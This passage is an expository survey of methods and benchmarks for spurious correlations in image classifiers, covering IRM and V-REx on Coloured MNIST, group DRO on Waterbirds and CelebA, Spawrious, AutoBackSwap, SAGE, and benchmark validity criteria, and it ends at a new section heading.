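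A network that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is underconfident where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and overconfident where the agreement is 80%. The gradients in the two environments have opposite signs, but the penalty squares them, so they don't cancel. For the best ERM rule, which uses both colour and shape, they are about −0.058 and +0.058, and their squares sum to only 0.0067. That rule's losses in the two environments sum to 0.71, compared with 1.12 for the shape rule, which has no penalty. The shape rule therefore has the lower penalised loss only if the penalty weight λ is above about 62. According to *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a related penalty based on the variance of gradients, Arjovsky and colleagues used a far larger value, about 91,257 after a warm-up of 190 steps.

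### Results and how the settings were found

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs. Their oracle was a network trained with ERM on greyscale images, so it could not use colour.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

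The ERM network's training accuracy was above 85%, the most that any rule could reach on new images from the training environments, so it had evidently memorised some of the labels. IRMv1 removed most of the dependence on colour without any information identifying colour as the problem. Its test accuracy was still six percentage points below the greyscale network's, and its results varied more between runs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that the remaining dependence arises because few examples have extreme scores, which makes small differences between environments hard to estimate.

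The comparison also depended on knowledge of the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues ran a random search over IRMv1 hyperparameters and picked the network with the best minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment, but that they chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. Only IRMv1 therefore benefited from oracle selection.

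To remove that advantage, Kamath and colleagues ran both methods 100 times with random hyperparameters and the square loss. IRMv1 still generally had clearly lower test losses, so selection did not explain all of its benefit. However, the IRMv1 network that did best on its own training objective had a notably higher test loss than a network that always outputs zero, so the objective was a poor guide for choosing among the trained networks.

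The results also depend on when λ jumps. *Fishr* lists the warm-up among the settings found in a search over 50 trials, and *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original method works on Coloured MNIST only if the jump comes after roughly 200 to 300 steps. With batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values within each batch, the method worked fairly consistently without the jump, which makes the result look less accidental. On an extended version of the dataset, however, the original method did not work well with any timing.

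### Equalising the losses

A rule that relies on colour also has different losses in the two training environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses this directly. Its simpler method, V-REx, adds the variance of the training losses to the objective:

minimise over θ: Σₑ *R*ᵉ(θ) + β · Var(*R*¹(θ), …, *R*ᵐ(θ))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *m* for the number of training environments, and β for the strength of the penalty.

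The name comes from extending a trend. A colour rule with 85% confidence has a logistic loss of 0.34 where colour agrees with the label in 90% of images and 0.51 where it agrees in 80%. Since the loss is an average, it changes linearly with the level of agreement and would be 0.68 at 70% and 1.72 at 10%. The shape rule has a loss of 0.56 everywhere, which is higher than the colour rule's loss in both training environments but lower once agreement falls to 70%.

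V-REx may have to raise the loss in the easier environment. On Coloured MNIST, a penalty weight β of 100 gave the lowest loss in the worse of the two training environments, so a method that only minimised the worst training loss would have stopped there. Stronger penalties made performance more even across a wide range of levels of agreement between colour and label.

Equal losses are the wrong target if some environments are harder than others for reasons unrelated to the cues. Suppose a network predicts blood pressure, and one clinic's instrument gives noisier readings around the same average. The best prediction is the same at every clinic, but the loss is higher at that one. This prediction can satisfy IRM's penalty, but V-REx may worsen predictions at the other clinics to even out the losses. V-REx has the advantage under covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs changes, because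 it can still improve performance on inputs that are rare in training, while IRM has nothing to correct.

### When IRMv1 accepts a rule that uses colour

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a rule that is not invariant could satisfy both terms of their objective. Kamath and colleagues found such a rule by reducing Coloured MNIST to two inputs, *x*₁ for shape and *x*₂ for colour. Both inputs and the label *y* are either +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, while colour disagrees with it with probability β, which varies between environments. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in V-REx.

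Take a score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and the square loss, and write *a* = 1 − 2α and *b* = 1 − 2β. The gradient in IRMv1 is zero when

*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*ab* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

This has to hold for two different values of *b*. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2*w*₁*w*₂*a* = *w*₂, so either *w*₂ = 0, which ignores colour, or *w*₁ = 1/(2*a*). Substituting the second value back gives *w*₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4*a*²). This second solution exists only if *a*² is greater than 1/2, which means shape disagrees with the label in fewer than 14.6% of examples (or more than 85.4%). Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM. With the logistic loss, they found the same problem when the disagreement rate is below about 7.7%.

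The original dataset, with 25% of labels flipped, lies outside both ranges. Kamath and colleagues analysed a case inside both, where shape predicts the label correctly in 90% of examples, and colour does so in 80% of examples in one training environment and 75% in the other. They compared ERM, the two-level IRM problem, and the limit of IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity. The table gives square losses.

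| Environment | ERM | Two-level IRM | IRMv1, limit of large λ | Always output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour right in 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, colour right in 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, colour right in 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and a larger λ makes this worse. Its scores are slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in the gradient because it is averaged over all the examples in an environment. They can't cancel in the two-level problem, where the last layer can be any function, so the relation between score and label has to match across environments at every value of the score. Adding more training environments does not help IRMv1 if colour predicts the label correctly in more than about 72% of the examples in each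 of them.

All three trained rules in this example follow shape, so their accuracy is 90% in every environment. The failure appears only in the loss, which reflects misplaced confidence. The failure was also milder in trained networks than in the calculation, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. It became clearer when Kamath and colleagues processed shape and colour in separate branches of the network and swapped their roles, making colour the core cue.

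V-REx avoids this problem, at least for the same two inputs and the logistic loss. Any positive weight on colour lowers the loss on examples where colour predicts the label correctly and raises it on the others. If colour agrees with the label at different rates in two environments, their losses can therefore be equal only if the weight is zero.

IRM can select a poor model even when the two-level problem is solved exactly. Kamath and colleagues constructed environments with two cues whose relations to the label never change. One cue is usually absent in some environments, which makes it uninformative there. If that cue is common in all the training environments, IRM selects it because it gives a lower training loss, but in the worst environment it does no better than always outputting zero. Both cues are core cues by the definition used here, so stability alone does not determine which model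 to choose.

### More spurious features than environments

Coloured MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, whereas the background of a photograph can vary in many ways. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse data with many core and spurious features. Each feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the label, and for the spurious features the centre and spread also depend on the environment. The network receives a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each training environment.

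When the mixture and the network's representation are both linear, IRM finds the best rule that uses only core features if there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, its solution relies on spurious features, and some rule that uses only spurious features has a lower training loss than the best core rule.

The number of environments matters because many unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Requiring a weighted sum of the spurious features to predict the label in the same way in every environment gives one equation per environment, with the weights as unknowns. With two environments and ten spurious features, two equations constrain ten unknowns, so a solution generally exists. Adding a third or fourth environment still leaves solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for the linear case that also needed many environments, but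 they called this requirement pessimistic because two had been enough in their experiments.

For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a rule can very nearly satisfy the penalised objective, and agree with the best core rule on almost all training data, yet behave like ERM on data far from the training environments. If the test environment reverses the spurious correlations, the rule's accuracy is almost zero. The penalty does not detect this because it measures the rule's behaviour only on training data. Corollaries extend the results to V-REx and similar methods.

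This theorem proves that such a rule exists but does not show that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues also note that it depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation treat each one separately. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, red and green versions of every digit occur in all three environments, and only their proportions change. The theorem therefore does not contradict the success of IRMv1 there. It is more relevant to the wildlife cameras of Beery and colleagues, where a new location can have a background that no training picture contains.

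### Repairs to the penalties

IRMv1 can also fail because data are finite. Kamath and colleagues took three training environments in which the large-λ limit of IRMv1 finds the shape rule, then changed the probabilities by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. After the change, only a rule that always outputs zero satisfied the conditions exactly. With a finite λ, results stayed close to those for the original probabilities until λ passed a certain point, where the score abruptly fell to zero. A penalty can therefore be too weak to stop the model using colour, or so strong that the model learns nothing. Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting any last layer that is nearly optimal in each environment, but describe a practical version of this as an open problem.

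*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports such a collapse on a Coloured MNIST task whose losses match the construction above. One way of enforcing the IRMv1 penalty gave a loss of 0.69 in both training and test, which is ln 2, the loss of a network that always gives both labels a probability of one half. A second way gave 0.62 in training and 0.69 in test. The paper's replacement for the IRM condition, called the reciprocal twin of IRM, had a test loss of 0.64 when enforced in the second way, compared with 0.58 for an oracle and 1.44 for ERM. On another version of the task, the test losses were 0.29 for the replacement, 0.47 for the better form of IRMv1 and 0.24 for the oracle.

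In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) modify V-REx, which they argue lacks a theoretical basis. They change the penalty slightly by using the square root of the variance, give a theoretical basis for the new penalty, and derive a scheme for tuning its weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues nevertheless list the modified method among those that share IRM's weaknesses.

IRM's success on one set of coloured digits does not guarantee success on another. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM code on a differently coloured MNIST. It divided the training data either into four environments, each with a fixed colour per label, or into two environments that mixed the colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in either case, although a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. Gulrajani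 and Lopez-Paz found that well-tuned ERM was hard to beat on broader collections of images.

### A known answer and a staged reversal

The probabilities are known here, unlike in collections of ordinary photographs, so we can check the explanation of ERM's failure numerically. The best rule for the training data should have a logistic loss of 0.35 on that data and 1.38 after the reversal. The ERM losses in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* were 0.36 and 1.44. The greyscale network's results also let us separate the difficulty of reading digits, which lowers accuracy by about two points, from the harm caused by colour.

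The size of IRM's advantage, however, depends on the choice of test environment. A classifier that uses only colour beats one that uses only shape wherever colour agrees with the label in more than 75% of images. At 70% agreement it would score 70%, about the same as the IRMv1 network scored on its training data. ERM does so badly because agreement drops to 10% in the test environment, a figure that Arjovsky and colleagues chose. Testing at 10% shows whether a network depends on colour, but not how often a cue reverses in practice or whether giving up 10 points of accuracy on familiar data is a good trade.

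The flipped labels are also a design choice. Without them, shape would predict the label perfectly, and the log-odds argument for favouring colour would no longer hold. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often stable, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from elsewhere, such as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

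Colour is also unusually easy to remove. Anyone who knows that colour is the spurious cue can convert the digits to greyscale and train with ERM, which gave better test accuracy than IRMv1. There is no equally simple way to remove the background from a photograph.

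## Experiments with constructed backgrounds: Waterbirds and later benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds benchmark by cutting birds out of photographs along their outlines and pasting them onto other scenes. As with Coloured MNIST, the researchers decide how often the spurious cue agrees with the label, but the birds and the scenery come from real photographs. They also did not flip any labels, so the shape of the bird should be enough to predict the label.

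### Pasting birds onto scenery

The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which records each bird's species and exact outline. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds, such as albatrosses and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They pasted each bird onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs, using oceans or natural lakes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forests for land. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the sizes of the four groups formed by bird type and background.

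| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. This makes accuracy on rare groups easier to estimate, but it gives the developer more information than a random split would. A random fifth of the skewed data would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. They compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so their averages reflect performance on the skewed mixture rather than on the balanced test images.

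Researchers can use CelebA, the set of celebrity portraits, to check whether a result depends on pasting objects onto backgrounds. Its images are unaltered, and hair colour and gender were already correlated in the collection.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

With ERM, 56 images out of 4,795 have little influence. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst, an objective called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

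minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), summing over the *n*_g examples in group *g*

A network with a low value of this objective has a low loss on any mixture of the training groups, because the loss on a mixture cannot exceed the loss on its worst group. Training requires a group label for every image, but the finished network does not use these labels.

An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own version gives each group a weight *q*_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and changes the weights gradually:

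1. Choose a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose that all four weights start at 0.25, η is 0.01, and the losses are 2.0 for waterbirds on land, 0.5 for landbirds on water and 0.1 for each majority group. If the losses stayed the same while the procedure drew 100 examples from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land would rise to 0.66 and that of each majority group would fall to about 0.10. In practice, the network learns during training, so the loss on waterbirds on land falls and weight shifts to another group. Training time differs from that of ordinary SGD by less than 5%.

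### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

With the usual settings, ERM and group DRO both fitted almost every training image. This brought both the average loss and the highest group loss close to zero, which left group DRO little to improve. The two methods had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA test images. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds, so the path taken during training still affected the result there.

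Regularisation is anything that limits how closely a network fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms. One was a penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other was early stopping, after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
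|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ERM worse and group DRO better on the worst group. When a network cannot fit all the training data, its errors under ERM fall mostly on the smallest group, which contributes least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, the ERM network on Waterbirds classified 97.6% of the training images correctly but only 35.7% of its worst training group. The group DRO network reached 97.5% on its worst training group, and much of that accuracy carried over to test images.

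The smallest group still overfitted most. Its accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, choosing *C* on the validation set. The best value for Waterbirds was *C* = 2, which adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training continues to favour the smaller group until its loss is about 0.23 lower than the larger group's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

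Sampling all groups equally often is simpler than group DRO and achieves much of its gain over ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA. With tuned settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Group DRO's adaptive weights made a larger difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are correlated with the label "contradiction". Equal sampling reached 64.8% on this dataset, below the 66.4% of ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal weights can overemphasise a small group at the expense of the others. When the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, some fixed set of group weights leads to the same solution as group DRO, but for deep networks such a set may not exist.

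Group DRO also remained effective when the groups were poorly specified. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender attribute with lipstick-wearing and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained with the correct groups.

### Shifts within a group

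Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the groups, but it assumes that the training examples in each group are representative of that group. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may not be. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) therefore also allows for shifts within each group.

A method's ambiguity set is the collection of distributions it guards against. For group DRO, it contains every mixture of the training groups. Jo and colleagues enlarge this set in the space of the last layer's input features. For each example, they search for the point *z*′ with the highest loss within ε/√*n*_g of the example's features, where *n*_g is the size of its group, and train the network on *z*′. They then update the group weights as in group DRO. The radius is about eight times as large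 for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, because the smaller sample is less reliable.

To test this, they changed one minority group between the training and test sets. In CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training set, and all of them did in the test set.

| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA with added shift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Progressive data expansion | 91.0% | 56.3% |
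| Hierarchical ambiguity set | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Progressive data expansion, which starts from a group-balanced subset and gradually adds data, scored highest on the original test but lowest of the three on the altered one. A high worst-group accuracy can therefore depend on minority-group test examples resembling the few in the training set. The enlarged set helped, but a change as ordinary as glasses still lowered the score by 18 points.

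### ImageNet-9 and Spawrious

ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues released in 2020, contains ImageNet photographs with the foreground or background swapped or removed, to separate the contribution of the object from that of its surroundings. Removing the object, as in the experiment on seals, shows only whether the background holds usable information, whereas keeping the object and swapping the background tests whether the network relies on the background. ImageNet-9 can be less useful for ranking training methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) included a version called ImageNetBG, on which an ordinary ERM network did about equally well on every group, leaving almost no gap for a method that protects the worst group to close.

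Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, generated whole pictures instead of pasting parts together. They prompted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with descriptions of four dog breeds in six places, varying the fur colour, pose and time of day. A second model captioned each picture, and they discarded pictures whose captions lacked important words such as "dog". The benchmark has 152,064 images in six versions. Three versions are one-to-one, with a separate background for each breed, and three are many-to-many, with a pair of breeds sharing a pair of backgrounds. The table shows the hard version of each type.

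| Breed | One-to-one, main training background | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training backgrounds | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |

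In the one-to-one versions, the main background appears in 97% of each breed's pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest show a background common to all four breeds, here the beach. In the test pictures, each breed appears on another breed's main training background, such as bulldogs on the dachshunds' mountain, so a network that used only the background would get every test picture wrong.

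The many-to-many versions contain no such exceptions, so methods that depend on a few examples with unusual backgrounds have none to use. In the training pictures, a beach means that the dog is either a bulldog or a dachshund, and a network has to use the dog's appearance to tell which. But it can still use the background to narrow the choice to those two breeds. A network that did this would classify every training picture correctly and every test picture incorrectly.

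The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. CORAL penalises differences in feature means and covariances between environments.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| Group DRO | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
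| IRM | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new pictures from the training distribution, so these differences were almost invisible in accuracy on familiar data. The networks scored far above the 0% they would have got by using only the background, but their mistakes still followed the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one version, the ERM network's most common error was to call a dachshund a labrador, and the test dachshunds were pictured in snow, as the labradors had been in training.

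The ranking of the methods was less stable than the table suggests. MMD-AAE had the highest average over the six versions with a ResNet-18, at 71.9%, but with the larger ResNet-50 it scored 70.2%, about the same as ERM. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well an ERM network performed, and they offer no theoretical reason why one assignment of backgrounds is harder than another. The gap between "easy" and "hard" may therefore be different for other methods.

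### Training without exceptions

Waterbirds offers a more direct test of what the exceptions contribute, because a researcher can delete them. Roder and Schweighofer trained several methods on the full training set and again on the 4,555 images in which bird and background match. They compared them with their own method, Automated Background Swapping (AutoBackSwap), which creates new exceptions:

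1. Mark which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the bird in 287 training images, and train a small network to do the same for the remaining images.
2. Cut out each bird and fill the hole in the background with a generative model.
3. Paste birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, with some shifting, turning and resizing, and train the classifier on the results.

One annotator marked the 287 images in a little over four hours. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

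| Method | With all four groups | With matching backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Counterfactual training with exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Without the 240 exceptions, group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ERM. One would expect this from their designs, because reweighting the remaining groups cannot separate the bird from its background. Counterfactual training (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) and AutoBackSwap also use a person's judgement about which part of the picture matters.

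AutoBackSwap's performance depends mostly on that judgement. Filling the hole with the average colour of the background lowered the score by only about two points compared with using the generative model, but performance dropped sharply when the marked squares left out parts of the bird. Drawing backgrounds at random from the entire training set, regardless of label, gave 91.7% in the harder setting. Waterbirds also suits the method unusually well, because its test images are birds pasted onto unrelated scenes and AutoBackSwap trains the classifier on pictures made by nearly the same process. The score is therefore good evidence that the method breaks the link between bird and background, but weaker evidence about how it performs on birds photographed in their actual surroundings.

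A second test used Spurious Vehicles, a set of generated images of four kinds of vehicle in four settings. In the training data, each kind of vehicle always appeared in the same setting. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ERM and 87.2% for AutoBackSwap. AutoBackSwap's advantage thus extends to images that were not made by pasting objects onto backgrounds, although Roder and Schweighofer designed both the benchmark and the method.

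They also tested large pretrained models without training them on these tasks. On Waterbirds, a version of CLIP reached 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 vision-language model that reasons in text before it answers, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction. The pictures were the same in both cases, so the drop suggests that the model uses the background by default. The low absolute scores are harder to interpret because the model has to both recognise a tern and classify it as a "waterbird", and a worst-group score combines errors from both steps.

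On Spawrious the order partly reversed. In the medium one-to-one version, CLIP scored 90.3% on its worst group, Qwen3-VL 85.7% and AutoBackSwap 72.5%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many pictures of dogs in the pretraining data and to the lack of a strong natural link between these breeds and backgrounds. CLIP may also have benefited because Stable Diffusion, which generated the pictures, and this version of CLIP were both trained on images from the LAION collections, so the generated dogs may resemble CLIP's training images unusually closely. Either way, a pretrained model's high score on Spawrious does not show that it ignores backgrounds in general.

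### Generating the missing groups

AutoBackSwap requires someone to know that the background is the problem. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) try to remove that requirement. They group the training images by the similarity of their features in a pretrained network, expecting images with the same conspicuous spurious cue to fall in the same cluster. They then adapt Stable Diffusion to produce more images like those in each cluster, and generate as many as the original training set contains, favouring the rare clusters. Finally, they retrain the last layer on a second, balanced set of generated images.

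Without any group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Luo and colleagues report 73.2% and 44.6% for ERM, and 88.7% and 78.0% for the best earlier methods that also used no group labels in training or validation. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. Luo and colleagues note that a small cluster may not be a minority group, since its images may share only a pose or a kind of lighting. The clusters were useful on these two datasets, but on data with a subtler spurious cue, the features might group the images by something else.

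### Wrong labels and incompatible scores

In 2022, Asgari and colleagues reported that three species labelled as waterbirds in Waterbirds are landbirds. Jo and colleagues noticed the effect of this error when they tried to make the test harder. In their version, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. This should have lowered accuracy, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.7%. They traced the rise to the mislabelled species, since restricting the group to waterfowl and seabirds would have removed those birds from it.

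With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original test and the hierarchical method scored 95.1%, so the altered test was harder after all. The correction raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points. On the uncorrected data, the two methods had differed by 0.2 points, and two other methods that use group labels, progressive data expansion and last-layer retraining, were within half a point of group DRO. Differences that small on Waterbirds are weak evidence of which method copes better with backgrounds, since a method's score may drop when it classifies a mislabelled bird correctly.

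Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, even for the same method. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds.

| Reported by | ERM | Group DRO | New method in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | Group DRO |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | 82.2% | 93.0% |

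Group DRO's scores in the table vary by nine points and ERM's by twelve. One known difference between the papers is that Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, while Sagawa and colleagues and Jo and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy. AutoBackSwap's lead over group DRO is about 11 points in its own paper, but less than two against group DRO's highest score in the table.

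Spawrious has a similar problem. On the easy one-to-one version, Roder and Schweighofer report an average accuracy of 93.3% with ERM, while Lynch and colleagues reported 77.5% with the same type of network. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the original comparison. For the many-to-many versions, the Spawrious paper and its published code match background assignments to difficulty levels differently, so two papers may use the same name for different tests.

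### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

Bell and colleagues found that benchmarks for spurious correlations rank methods in different orders, though the orders should be roughly the same if each benchmark measures how well a method resists spurious cues. In published results for 22 methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with that on CelebA, and negatively correlated with that on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. Last-layer retraining on balanced groups ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

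They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: a network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree most with others in which the spurious cue causes a similar amount of difficulty.

For the third criterion they need a measure of that difficulty. They train one network with ERM and another with a loss that gives small groups more weight, then compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

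*K* = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ERM network) ]

A large *K* means that discouraging the use of the spurious cue helps a lot. *K* rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or blurred the birds with noise, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, and found that it had the same *K* as Waterbirds.

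The two spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in *K* grows, so a higher number is better.

| Benchmark | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread across methods | *K* | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
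| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| Coloured MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG failed all three criteria, and MultiNLI failed the third. Waterbirds and CelebA passed, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, reinforce views that can harm people the labels do not fit.

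*K* explains the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++. Its value for NICO++ is −0.47, which means that discouraging the network from using the spurious cue made it perform worse on the worst group. The difficulty of NICO++ therefore comes mostly from something else, so a method can do well on one benchmark and badly on the other without either result being due to chance.

The measure has its own weaknesses. It relies on reweighting, which is one of the methods being compared, although using group DRO instead gave almost identical results. Each convergent validity figure comes from a line fitted to fewer than ten other benchmarks. Benchmarks that pass and fail can also have similar scores, as with the spread across methods of 2.95 for MetaShift and 2.16 for ImageNetBG.

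The best method differed even between two benchmarks built on the same plan. LISA, which blends pairs of training images, scored highest on Waterbirds with 87.0%, while simple reweighting scored highest on Citybirds with 90.5%. Reweighting was only 0.3 points behind LISA on Waterbirds, so the change in ranking may mean very little. Across all the benchmarks, simple reweighting, resampling and group DRO were among the few methods with consistently high scores.

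Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute *K* for a new dataset and use the method that performed best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. In their tests, this gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets. On four of those five, the gain over using the method with the best average across all benchmarks was two points or less. On MetaShift, the method chosen this way scored 72.3%, while another would have scored 80.0%.

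### What pasted and generated images can establish

When a network is less accurate on waterbirds pasted onto forests than on waterbirds pasted onto lakes, the background is very likely the cause. Both groups contain the same kinds of bird, and every picture was cut and pasted in the same way, so traces of the process do not reveal the label. The wildlife camera images of Beery and colleagues do not support the same conclusion, because more than the scenery changes between locations.

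Pasting an animal onto a new background also destroys natural relations between the two, such as a swimming duck's legs being under water and its size fitting the waves around it. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their recombined pictures can be implausible and that training on them might cause new failures in sensitive uses. Generated pictures avoid the cut edges but give the researcher less control. In Spawrious, the breed label comes from the prompt, and a caption that contains "dog" does not confirm that the picture shows a corgi.

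AutoBackSwap has no counterpart for CelebA, because a mask that separates a bird from a lake cannot separate a face from the gender that an annotator assigned to it. The AutoBackSwap paper says that the method does not deal with spurious cues in the object itself. Like the reversal in Coloured MNIST, the balanced test does not indicate how often a classifier in real use would be given an image of a waterbird in a forest.

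Bell and colleagues use Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, to show how far the benchmarks are from an ordinary problem. *K* is low for Dollar Street, even though vision models do worse on objects from non-Western regions, which seems like the kind of failure these methods should repair. Choosing a method by its results on the closest benchmark raised worst-group accuracy only from 58.65% to 59.25%.

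## Experiments on features learned but not used

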